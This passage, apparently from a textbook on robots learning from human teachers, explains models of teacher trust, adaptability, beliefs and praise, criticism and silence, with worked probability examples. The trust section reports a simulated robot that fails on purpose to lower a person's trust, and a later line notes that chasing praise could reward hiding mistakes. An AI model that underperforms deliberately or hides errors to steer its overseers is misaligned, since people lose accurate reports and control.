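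Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that many kinds of behaviour fit this pattern, though people often don't think of them as choices. Demonstrating a task, pushing the robot away and turning it off are all choices, but from different sets of options. The robot also has to translate each option into something it can assign a value to. Pressing a stop button has no value in itself, so the model uses the value of the result, the robot staying where it is.

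| Signal | What the teacher chose from |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | All the ways they could have carried out the movement |
| Comparison | The two arrangements the robot showed them |
| Correction by pushing | Leaving the robot on its path or moving it onto a nearby one |
| Stopping the robot | Letting it continue or keeping it where it is |

This puts very different signals on one scale. Suppose continuing is worth 1 if the robot is moving the right object and −1 if it is moving the wrong one, while stopping is worth 0. At β = 1, a teacher lets the robot continue with probability 0.73 if the object is right and 0.27 if it is wrong. Not pressing the stop button is therefore as informative as picking up the fork was in the earlier example. If the signals are independent given the task, the robot can multiply their effects on the odds and doesn't need a separate learning method for each kind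 of signal.

The difficulty is deciding what the teacher's options were. If the spoon was hidden behind a jug and the teacher could see only the fork, picking up the fork doesn't show which they would have preferred. When a teacher presses an approval button, they may be comparing this ball with the other balls or this distance with the other distances. The communicative intention is, in effect, an unknown set of options. The robot must also decide how many choices the teacher has made. If it counts every half-second in which they don't press stop as a new choice, ten seconds of silence will multiply the odds by e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, though the teacher may have made only one decision or none.

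The way a programmer lists the teacher's options also affects what the robot infers, even if nothing about the teacher changes. Suppose the teacher could have picked up the spoon in nine slightly different ways, and the model counts each separately. At β = 1, seeing the teacher pick up the fork now raises the robot's belief that they want the fork to 0.86 instead of 0.73, because the model gives someone who wants the spoon more ways to get it, and so a lower probability of picking up the fork.

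The Boltzmann rule does not account for reaction times, and it treats mistakes as random, although some people consistently make the same mistake because of a false belief or a lack of skill. It also assumes that people choose actions for the direct value of the outcome. A teacher may instead praise a poor attempt because it is better than the last one, or exaggerate a movement so that the robot understands.

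### Willingness to adapt

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents a model in which the person's willingness to adapt is the only hidden variable. In its task, a person and a robot called HERB have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that HERB faces either towards the door or away from it. HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the door only in the first case, but the person doesn't know this. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

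In the model, after a disagreement the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α and otherwise keeps to their own. α is the person's adaptability, which stays fixed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the robot starts by giving these five values equal probability and the person refuses to switch, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, in that order. The robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and after another refusal to 0.17.

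Suppose the better arrangement is worth 20 and the other 15, the team can finish one step after agreeing, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Insisting once more, and giving in if that fails, is worthwhile only if the probability that the person will switch is above one third. The robot should therefore insist at an average adaptability of 0.5 and give in at 0.25.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the full model online, where participants clicked buttons and watched videos of the robot. They encouraged people to prefer the worse arrangement by starting with the table turned slightly that way, and excluded anyone who chose the robot's arrangement at the start. This left 69 people in three groups. One group worked with a robot that never gave in, one with a robot that estimated their adaptability, and one with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them.

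Fifty-seven per cent of participants switched to the better arrangement with the robot that estimated adaptability, against 26 per cent with the robot that learned their preference. Everyone switched with the robot that never gave in, because they couldn't finish the task otherwise. But they rated it as less trustworthy than the robot that estimated adaptability. Both differences are only just significant (p = 0.036 and p = 0.048), so their exact size is uncertain.

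A pilot study with 30 people had shown how the model could misinterpret a person's actions. That version assumed that people took only the previous step into account. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot switched directions at the same moment. When the person then went back to their original direction, which the robot had just been using, the robot inferred that they were adapting to it, when they were insisting on their own choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues fixed this by having the model use the previous three steps. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses the same kind of model, in which a person's adaptability and the last few interactions determine whether they change their approach.

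Adaptability may not be a fixed property of a person. In a follow-up with 43 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues reset the robot's belief halfway through and had it try again to get people to switch. Those who hadn't adapted now trusted the robot more, but only 13 per cent of them switched. Another 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway. Of those who hadn't adapted with the table, 79 per cent didn't adapt in the hallway either, but only half of those who had adapted did so again. Adaptability in the first task explained about 12 per cent of the variation in the second.

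Some participants said they refused to give in to the robot in the hallway because it had given in to them over the table. If so, the robot was partly measuring what people had learned about it. A person with a low α may be stubborn or may expect the robot to give in.

People also respond differently to a robot's words than to its silent disagreement. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added a second hidden variable, compliance, the probability that a person follows a spoken command. In an experiment with 151 people, 60 per cent switched when the robot could only turn the table, and everyone switched when it could also say things like "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A robot with a single variable for responses to movement and speech would have inferred from a person's refusal to follow its movements that asking wouldn't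 help.

In a third group, the robot could say that it thought it knew the best way to do the task. Seventy-nine per cent of participants switched, not significantly more than without speech, and several doubted that the robot knew best. In the published version, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) added a more concrete reason, that the robot needed to see the door with its forward-facing camera. People who heard this were significantly more likely to adapt.

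All of these experiments assume that the robot knows which arrangement is better, but in teaching it is usually the teacher who knows. If someone wanted the robot facing away from the door because the floor was wet on the other side, the robot would interpret their insistence as low adaptability and learn nothing about the floor. A robot learning from a teacher would have to treat the task as hidden state too, so that a refusal could be evidence about either the task or the teacher's adaptability.

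### Trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) makes trust the hidden variable and fits the rest of the human model to data. A person and a robot clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. If the robot succeeds, the team gets 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. The score doesn't change if the robot drops a bottle or the person steps in.

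Trust runs from 1 to 7. After each success, failure or intervention, the person's new trust depends on their old trust plus some random variation. The rule for behaviour is a Boltzmann choice with β = 1:

P(let the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure)))

Here b is the person's estimate of the probability of success, which depends on their trust and on the object, and the two r terms are the points for success and failure. Someone who gives the robot a 90 per cent chance with the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points, and lets it continue with probability 0.86. A second person, who gives it a 60 per cent chance, expects to lose 1.8 points and lets it continue with probability 0.14. For a bottle, the same difference in confidence lowers the probability of letting the robot continue only from 0.71 to 0.65. A robot without a variable for trust could easily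 conclude that the second person wanted the glass left on the table.

Under this formula, the chance that someone lets the robot lift a bottle can never exceed 0.73, however much they trust it, because a bottle is worth at most 1 point. The Boltzmann rule makes low-stakes choices almost random, and Chen and colleagues' model has no separate rationality parameter to adjust this.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and answered four questions about their trust in it after every object. They could therefore measure trust while building the model, although it was hidden from the robot later on. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed. A model of behaviour that included trust fitted the data slightly better than one without it, with log-likelihoods of −153.4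 and −156.4. The trust model has at least three extra parameters, so a standard correction for model size would leave the two about level.

The evidence from using the model is stronger. Chen and colleagues compared a robot that accounted for trust in its planning with one that ignored it. Both robots always succeeded. The robot that ignored trust moved the glass first because it was worth the most, while the trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they stepped in 71 per cent less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

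This supports the idea that trust affects what people do. But a robot that always took the bottles first might have done just as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much estimating each person's trust helped. Average trust also developed similarly in both groups. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to the larger effect of early successes, which helped the robot that started with the glass.

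Chen and colleagues also computed what the robot should do if it was likely to break the glass and could fail on purpose. The robot first tried the can, to see whether the person stepped in. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that they would stop it from taking the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy lost 1.36 points on average, against 1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. Chen and colleagues tested it only on simulated people, whose reactions came from the same fitted model the robot planned with.

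### Teachers who change their mind, haven't decided or have the facts wrong

Most of these models assume that the teacher has a fixed task in mind and understands the situation. Suppose a teacher chooses the fork ten times and then decides they want the spoon. At β = 1, a robot that assumes the task never changes will have reached odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the fork. It will need ten choices of the spoon to return to even odds.

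The robot can avoid this problem if its rule for change allows a 2 per cent chance at each step that the teacher has switched tasks. Its belief in the fork then levels off at about 0.99 and drops below one half at the fourth choice of the spoon. However, ordinary mistakes also have more effect. Two mistaken choices of the spoon would lower this robot's belief in the fork to 0.77, but would barely change the belief of the robot with the fixed task.

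A teacher who doesn't yet know what they want is harder to represent, because the robot is trying to infer a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose such a teacher chooses the fork, the fork and then the spoon. At β = 3, the spoon choice cancels one fork choice, and the other makes the robot 95 per cent sure that they want the fork. It would do better with a third possibility, "undecided", under which either choice has probability 0.5. If all three possibilities are equally likely at the start, the same choices give the fork a probability of 0.25, the spoon 0.01 and undecided 0.73. The robot might then show the teacher some finished tables instead of asking for another choice. It still wouldn't know what the teacher will want after seeing them. That preference may depend on what the robot shows them, in which case the change rule has to include that effect.

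When a teacher has the facts wrong, the robot has to infer what they want and what they believe at the same time. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well AI systems understand people's behaviour from video and text, includes questions about this. In one type, a person searching a home passes a container and doesn't go back to check it, even after failing to find what they want elsewhere. This suggests they don't think the object is in there. If the container does hold a spoon, they may be looking for something else, or they may want the spoon and be wrong about where it is.

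*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general calculation. For a person's goal g, their beliefs b₀ to b_T, the states of the world s₀ to s_T and their actions a₁ to a_T, it is:

P(g, b₀:T | a₁:T) ∝ Σₛ P(g) · P(s₀) · P(b₀ | s₀) · Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · P(bₜ | sₜ)

The important term is P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g), because people act on what they believe, which may differ from how things are. The last term describes how their beliefs change in response to the world. The paper's implementation assumes that the person knows the true state, so only the observer is uncertain. This makes the calculation much easier, but the model cannot represent a person who is mistaken about the world.

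Suppose forks are in the left drawer and spoons in the right, and the robot considers the teacher equally likely to want either. There is a 0.2 probability that the teacher has the drawers mixed up, and a 0.9 probability that they open the drawer they think is correct. The teacher opens the left drawer.

| Wants | Has the drawers | Prior | Probability of opening the left drawer | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
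| Fork | Right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Fork | Mixed up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Spoon | Right | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Spoon | Mixed up | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot is 74 per cent sure that the teacher wants a fork. It would have been 90 per cent sure if it had assumed that the teacher knew where everything was. The teacher then closes the drawer without taking anything, which someone who wanted a fork would do 5 per cent of the time and someone who wanted a spoon 95 per cent of the time. The robot is now 87 per cent sure that the teacher wants a spoon, compared with 68 per cent under that assumption. It also infers that the teacher probably had the drawers mixed up, so it could tell them where the spoons are.

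People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy et al., 2018) infers these mistaken beliefs about dynamics from behaviour. Suppose a teacher steering a robot arm stops its fork one inch short of the plate every time. They may want the fork there, or they may want it to touch the plate and expect the arm to slide a little further. More examples of the same movement won't show which is true. The robot could have the teacher steer towards a goal it already knows, such as a mark on the table. If they stop an inch short of that too, they probably expect the arm to slide.

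A teacher may also be right about the robot in one respect and wrong in another. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that doesn't know where one of the bins is and can't lift a bottle full of water. Someone who sees it knock a bin off the table will probably move the bin next time, but still has no reason to empty the bottle. The model therefore tracks what the person has learned about each of the robot's actions. Each time the person sees an action, they learn its results with probability α, and they remember what they have learned.

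When the robot can't directly see whether someone has learned, each action can be in one of three states: not yet tried, tried but possibly not understood, or understood. Ten actions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that teams did significantly better with this model than with policies that assumed people would adopt the robot's whole plan at once. The model still assumes, optimistically, that anyone who knows an action's results will always respond to it in the best way.

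### Where the numbers come from

A human model contains many probabilities, which researchers can set by hand, fit to data or, in some cases, get from a language model. Most working systems mix these methods. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, learned part of their model from data and set the rest by hand, because it is difficult to record enough examples of people communicating with a robot. For example, they set by hand the penalty for interrupting someone making sandwiches. The penalty for a second message is 15 immediately after the first, about 3.9 after 1.5 seconds, and 1 from three seconds onwards. They chose these values to be reasonable relative to the task rewards. A developer can easily read and change such numbers, but they are not based on data from the person making the sandwiches.

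Data can show that an intuition is wrong. In the table-carrying work, Nikolaidis and colleagues first gave all five levels of adaptability equal probability. For the version with speech, they estimated each person's adaptability by dividing the number of times that person switched by the number of disagreements. They estimated compliance with spoken commands in the same way. Most people followed a command immediately, so the robot's starting beliefs about compliance and adaptability were quite different. The robot then adjusted both beliefs for each new person.

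Few data were available to estimate how a statement such as "I think I know the best way" changes adaptability. Only one person had an adaptability of 0.75, so that person was pooled with people at neighbouring levels. A fitted model also reflects the particular people it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both their models to large differences between individuals. Their participants were all from the United States and knew the points for each object in advance, whereas a teacher at home will have their own views on how bad it would be to break a particular glass.

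Another limitation of both hand-set and fitted models is that somebody has to list the possible tasks first. Language models can help by suggesting what a person might want in a kitchen nobody has described in advance. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) points out that earlier systems combining language models with planners generally assumed that the robot knew the person's goal and could see everything relevant. It instead organises hypotheses into a tree and plans with a POMDP, so the robot can remain uncertain about the person's intention.

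Yu and colleagues use language models for a different part of the problem. In their guide-dog system, a camera on the person's chest takes a picture every half second. A vision-language model describes each picture, and a language model works out why an attempt failed. The person may have stood in the wrong place or misunderstood the robot's cue, and the two mistakes need different advice. In a controlled study with blindfolded sighted people, the coaching improved both learning and final performance compared with general spoken instructions. The study compares complete coaching systems, so it doesn't show how often the language model found the right cause. The model also gives its diagnosis as text without probabilities, so a robot planning under uncertainty would still need an estimate of how likely each explanation was.

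Language models can also suggest goals that the person hasn't mentioned. In one experiment in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a model gets formal descriptions of the human's and the robot's views of a problem, along with the plan the human wants the robot to follow, and has to identify the human's true goals. This is difficult for a POMDP with a fixed list of goals, because the right answer may not be on the list. But one version of the prompt states that the robot has only some of the human's goals. A robot in a kitchen would have to work that out for itself, and consider that the person might have said everything they wanted. Another language model, DeepSeek, answered the model's questions, so this part of the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human answers.

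## How a teacher uses praise, criticism and silence

Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish mistakes. A dog trained this way can take getting no treat as a sign that it did something wrong. If its trainer only ever scolded, no scolding would mean that it had done well. A robot also has to interpret silence when it puts a fork beside a plate and the teacher does nothing. The meaning of that silence depends on the teacher's feedback strategy, which is their habit of when to praise, criticise or stay silent.

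Woodward and Wood's teachers had only one button, for approval, so the robot's model excluded criticism. A teacher with separate buttons for praise and criticism can use them in several ways, so the teacher's strategy becomes another hidden variable. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe this strategy with two numbers. They tested their method on the animated dog that people trained to chase rats out of a cornfield.

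### What silence means

In their model, the teacher first judges whether the robot's action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A teacher who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. A teacher who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it. This gives the probability of each signal:

| Signal | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
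|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Suppose ε is 0.2. For a teacher who only praises, μ⁺ is 0 and μ⁻ is 1, so silence has a probability of 0.2 after a right action and 0.8 after a wrong one. This makes silence 4 to 1 evidence that the action was wrong. For a teacher who only criticises, these probabilities swap, and silence is 4 to 1 evidence that the action was right. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or a wrong action, so it carries no information.

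Praise means the same thing whatever the teacher's strategy, because the factor (1 − μ⁺) appears in both columns and cancels. At ε = 0.2, praise is 4 to 1 evidence that the action was right. Silence can be equally strong evidence, but only if the teacher's strategy is extreme. If a teacher praises 90 per cent of the actions they think are right and criticises 10 per cent of those they think are wrong, their silence is about 2.8 to 1 evidence of a mistake.

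These odds compare one action being right with it being wrong, but the dog has to find the right one of four directions. If it starts with equal belief in each, runs up and gets silence from a teacher who only praises, its belief in "up" falls from 0.25 to 0.08, and its belief in each other direction rises only to 0.31. Silence from a teacher who only criticises raises its belief in "up" to 0.57. The second silence is much more useful because it favours one direction, while the first leaves three equally likely.

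Loftin and colleagues call the basic algorithm SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. After each signal, it multiplies the probability of every possible response to that situation by the matching entry in the table, and when that situation recurs it chooses the most probable response. It doesn't plan its actions to gather information, and it requires values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance.

### Which strategies people use

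To find out how people teach, Loftin and colleagues counted how often each trainer responded to right and wrong actions. A balanced trainer responded to more than half of each. A reward-focused trainer responded to most right actions but to fewer than half of the wrong ones, and a punishment-focused trainer did the opposite. An inactive trainer responded to fewer than half of each.

| Strategy | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
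|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

The conference version reports the volunteer figures as numbers of participants, while the journal version reports them as numbers of training sessions. The journal version must be correct, because only 169 volunteers enrolled.

Reward-focused teaching accounts for 55 per cent of the volunteers' sessions but only 11 per cent of the paid workers'. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, and in their first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The researchers also left out paid sessions in which the agent had learned less than half the task. A robot's starting belief about silence should therefore depend on who is likely to teach it. The table gives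 little reason to expect a teacher who mostly criticises.

The agent's appearance made no significant difference to how people taught, either between a dog and a robot or between a snake and an arrow. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24 per cent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14 per cent without the cry. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such details affect how people teach, but their tests found no significant difference, so the cry is only a plausible influence.

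Trainers also made mistakes. The estimated error rate, based only on actions that got an explicit response, was 0.085 among the volunteers and 0.034 in one of the paid studies. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing. At an error rate of 0.085, praise is about 11 to 1 evidence that the action was right, so a robot that assumes an error rate of ε = 0.2 learns more cautiously than it needs to. SABL also lacks the reaction times that Woodward and Wood include, so when a press comes late, it attributes it to the wrong action.

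### Inferring the strategy

A robot can work out a teacher's strategy from situations where it already knows the right answer. Suppose it has learned from praise that the fork goes on the left of the plate. It then puts the fork on the right twice, and the teacher says nothing. At the start, the teacher is equally likely to be balanced (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1), reward-focused (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) or punishment-focused (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1), with ε = 0.05 in each case.

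| Strategy | Probability of silence after a known mistake | Belief after two silences |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reward-focused | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The robot can use this when it puts a spoon down somewhere new. Before the two mistakes, the teacher's silence would have given it no evidence about whether the spoon was in the right place, because the reward-focused and punishment-focused readings cancelled out. Now silence is evidence, by about 5 to 1, that the spoon is in the wrong place.

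The full algorithm, I-SABL ("inferring SABL"), considers every value of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1. It starts from a random guess at the right action in each situation, works out how well each strategy would explain the signals if that guess were true, and uses the result to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. At each round it gives every action a score:

score = v × (praises − criticisms) + w × silences

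Both weights, v and w, come from the strategies that currently fit best. v is positive as long as the teacher is right more often than wrong. w is negative if silence seems to follow mistakes and positive if it seems to follow correct actions.

In the first human study, SABL assumed a balanced strategy and so ignored silence, which means its large lead over the numerical learners can't have come from reading silence better. The second study tested whether reading silence helps by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. It enrolled 43 people, most with experience of training dogs, and 26 finished training at least one agent. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL pulled ahead later, which fits the theory that it first has to learn some right answers.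 SABL also learned more slowly than in the first study, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of dog trainers, whose silences it ignored.

This is good evidence that inferring the strategy helps with reward-focused teachers. It is weaker evidence about the general population, and the many dropouts make the percentages hard to interpret, since people may have given up on the learners that were doing badly. Loftin and colleagues didn't run the numerical learners in the second study, so we don't know how those learners would have performed with the dog trainers.

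Simulations show more clearly how much a wrong assumption hurts learning. An agent on a 15-by-15 grid had to learn which of 48 squares was its goal and which, if any, of two kinds of obstacle to avoid, making 192 possible tasks. The figures are the average number of steps before the right task became the most probable.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
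|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time when the teacher had a one-sided strategy. An agent that assumed the opposite strategy did much worse, because it took silence after each mistake as approval. When the teacher used a balanced or reward-focused strategy, I-SABL did nearly as well as an agent that knew the strategy from the start. With the punishment-focused teacher, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals, because it made fewer mistakes as it learned and could interpret the more frequent silence as approval. However, these teachers followed exactly the model that the agent used, and real teachers follow it less closely.

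### Ignoring silence

A robot that isn't sure what silence means can leave it out. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, take this approach with an algorithm called Advise. The teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is:

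C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give a probability of 0.94. The robot multiplies this by its own estimate from trial and error, so it can learn from the teacher and the environment at once. The model includes a probability L that the teacher responds at all, but L cancels out of the formula because it is the same for right and wrong actions. In Loftin and colleagues' terms, Advise assumes that every teacher is balanced.

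Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise learned faster than three methods that converted labels into rewards. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise was the best method in Frogger, but one of the others beat it in Pac-Man.

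In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated this with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and were silent 30 per cent of the time. On one of the two boards, the learner averaged 354 points with no teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. But the simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and criticised any move that departed from it, while people could approve of several good ones.

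They then told half of the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The average score fell to 371 with the first instruction and was 410 with the second. The first group may have scored lower because they had to reserve "correct" for moves they were sure were the best, which left the learner with less useful praise. The published margins of error treat each person's 30 learning runs as separate samples, so they understate how much the result could vary with a different 13 people. Still, a designer who wants silence to mean something can tell the teacher what it means, and should check that this doesn't make the other signals worse.

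### Reasons for going quiet

Some teachers change strategy as the robot improves. In Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, teachers used a different strategy in the second half of about 15 per cent of sessions. One participant at first praised every correct response and ignored mistakes, then praised only some correct responses once the dog was doing well, so silence meant a mistake early in the session but very little later on. I-SABL averages over the whole session and would miss this change, although a robot could allow for it by assuming a small chance at each step that the strategy has changed.

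Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, found more reasons for silence by asking people how they would help a robot learn. They showed 34 participants six videos of robots at different stages of learning and collected 204 answers. Some participants deliberately held back to let the robot explore or to see whether it had finished learning. Others were satisfied and saw nothing left to teach, and one did not know how else to help, having "reached the end of my wisdom".

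These reasons weaken the evidence from silence considerably. Suppose a teacher only praises, with ε = 0.2, and a robot repeats the same action ten times without a response. If the robot treats each silence as a separate judgement, it reaches odds of 4¹⁰, or over a million to one, that the action is wrong. If it instead starts with a 50 per cent belief that the teacher has decided to watch without responding, one silence favours a mistake by only 1.5 to 1, and all ten together by 1.1 to 1, because a long silence mostly suggests that the teacher isn't giving feedback.

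Some answers don't fit any feedback model. Participants wanted to give the robot a better gripper, add sensors or remove some of the vases it kept knocking into. A robot built to interpret only praise, criticism and silence could not interpret a teacher moving a vase. Hilpert and colleagues present their categories as exploratory. Nobody in the study could teach the robots, and a single investigator did the main coding, so the answers show what people might do but not how often.

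### Praise for improvement

Participants in that study judged each robot against its own earlier attempts as well as against the task. SABL and Advise cannot represent this, since both assume that an action is either always right or always wrong. A teacher might praise a robot for putting a fork down crooked when it has been dropping forks on the floor, then criticise the same placement a week later. Advise would count one label for the action and one against, and the two would cancel out.

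COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), assumes that feedback depends on the robot's current policy. It treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of doing what the robot would normally do there, and the advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s). Suppose a crooked fork is worth 6. If the robot's usual result is worth 3, the advantage is +3 and the teacher praises it. Once the usual result is worth 8, the advantage is −2 and the teacher can criticise the crooked fork without contradicting the earlier praise. When the robot always takes the best action, the advantage of that action is zero. This matches a finding cited by Cederborg and colleagues that people stop praising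 an agent once it seems to have learned the task.

According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the evidence for this assumption comes from people who watched a series of good, average and bad policies and gave feedback on them. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

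COACH adjusts the robot's policy directly and keeps no belief about the task or the teacher, so it can do badly with people who teach in a different way. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH for teachers who label actions as right or wrong, report immediate reward, or report advantage. They found that it can behave sub-optimally with all three kinds of teacher, and proved that a modified version converges for all of them. A POMDP could instead include "compares with the best action" and "compares with recent attempts" as possible feedback strategies, but it would also have to track what the teacher thinks the robot usually does.

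### Signals with no agreed meaning

So far the robot has known that one button means praise and the other criticism, even if people use them differently. In *A social learning formalism for learners*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) have the robot learn the meaning of every signal. They call each possible meaning an interpretation hypothesis. For example, a teacher with a plus and a minus button might be comparing the robot's last action with the best possible action, the best action the teacher has seen, or the robot's previous two or seven attempts.

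These hypotheses predict different signals, so the robot can test them. If it puts the fork down crooked in the same way three times in a row, a teacher who compares each attempt with the best placement should criticise all three, while a teacher who compares each attempt with the one before has no reason to criticise the second or third.

Cederborg and Oudeyer also suggest using a signal the robot understands to learn about one it doesn't. Once the robot has learned a simple task from demonstrations, it can look back over the session and see which faces the teacher made when an attempt failed. It can then use those faces to learn harder tasks.

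The robot's aim is to satisfy the teacher's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew and understood everything they consider relevant. In one of Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples, a teacher is delighted with a clean apartment but wouldn't be if they knew how much the noise had disturbed the neighbours. This aim differs from collecting praise, which might reward a robot for hiding its mistakes. Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge that success can't be measured under this definition, because nobody can observe what a fully informed version of the teacher would say.

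Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a known task to learn what facial expressions mean. They note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each person's pay depended on the taxi's score, so they presumably wanted it to do well. A neural network learned to estimate the points from their reactions, and could then rank a robot's attempts at sorting cans, a task it hadn't seen in training.

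The signal was weak, though. Before training the network, six of the researchers watched the recordings and tried to tell which objects were good and bad for the taxi. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so clearly. A robot that treats a facial expression as firm evidence would often be wrong, so it is safer to output a broad probability distribution, as this network does.

Words are easier to interpret, because a language model has already learned roughly how people express approval and annoyance. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people describe abstract shapes to a model, which had to select the right three to five out of ten. The people gave no explicit ratings. After each round of games, the original version of the model classified each of the model's choices in the transcripts by what the person said next. A complaint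 or correction counted as negative, and moving on to the next shape counted as positive. Training on the choices classified as positive raised the success rate from 31 to 82 per cent over six rounds.

The model could recognise feedback while it was still bad at the task because the two skills are fairly separate. A listener can tell that "not again" is a complaint without knowing which shape the speaker wanted. But treating moving on as approval also assumes a particular feedback strategy, and it would mislead the model if a person moved on because they had given up.

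### Learning the task and the teacher together

When the robot doesn't know the task or the teacher's strategy, it can keep a joint belief over both. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, write the update as:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · π(u | x, θ, φ)

Here θ is the task, φ the teaching strategy, x the visible situation and π the probability that a teacher with that task and strategy takes action u. In the paper's example, a person teaches a robot to sort short screws from long ones by pointing at a short screw. Some people choose a short screw at random, while others choose one near the boundary between short and long because it is more informative.

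For a simplified version, suppose screws come in lengths from 1 to 10, and the boundary, the longest length that counts as short, could be any of these. A helpful teacher always picks a screw of that length. The robot initially considers both strategies equally likely. The teacher points at a screw of length 4, which makes the robot 60 per cent sure that the boundary is at 4. If the teacher picks length 4 again from a fresh tray, the robot becomes 89 per cent sure of the boundary and 84 per cent sure that the choice is deliberate. If the second pick is length 2 instead, the teacher must be choosing at random, and the robot's belief that the boundary is at 4 falls to 33 per cent.

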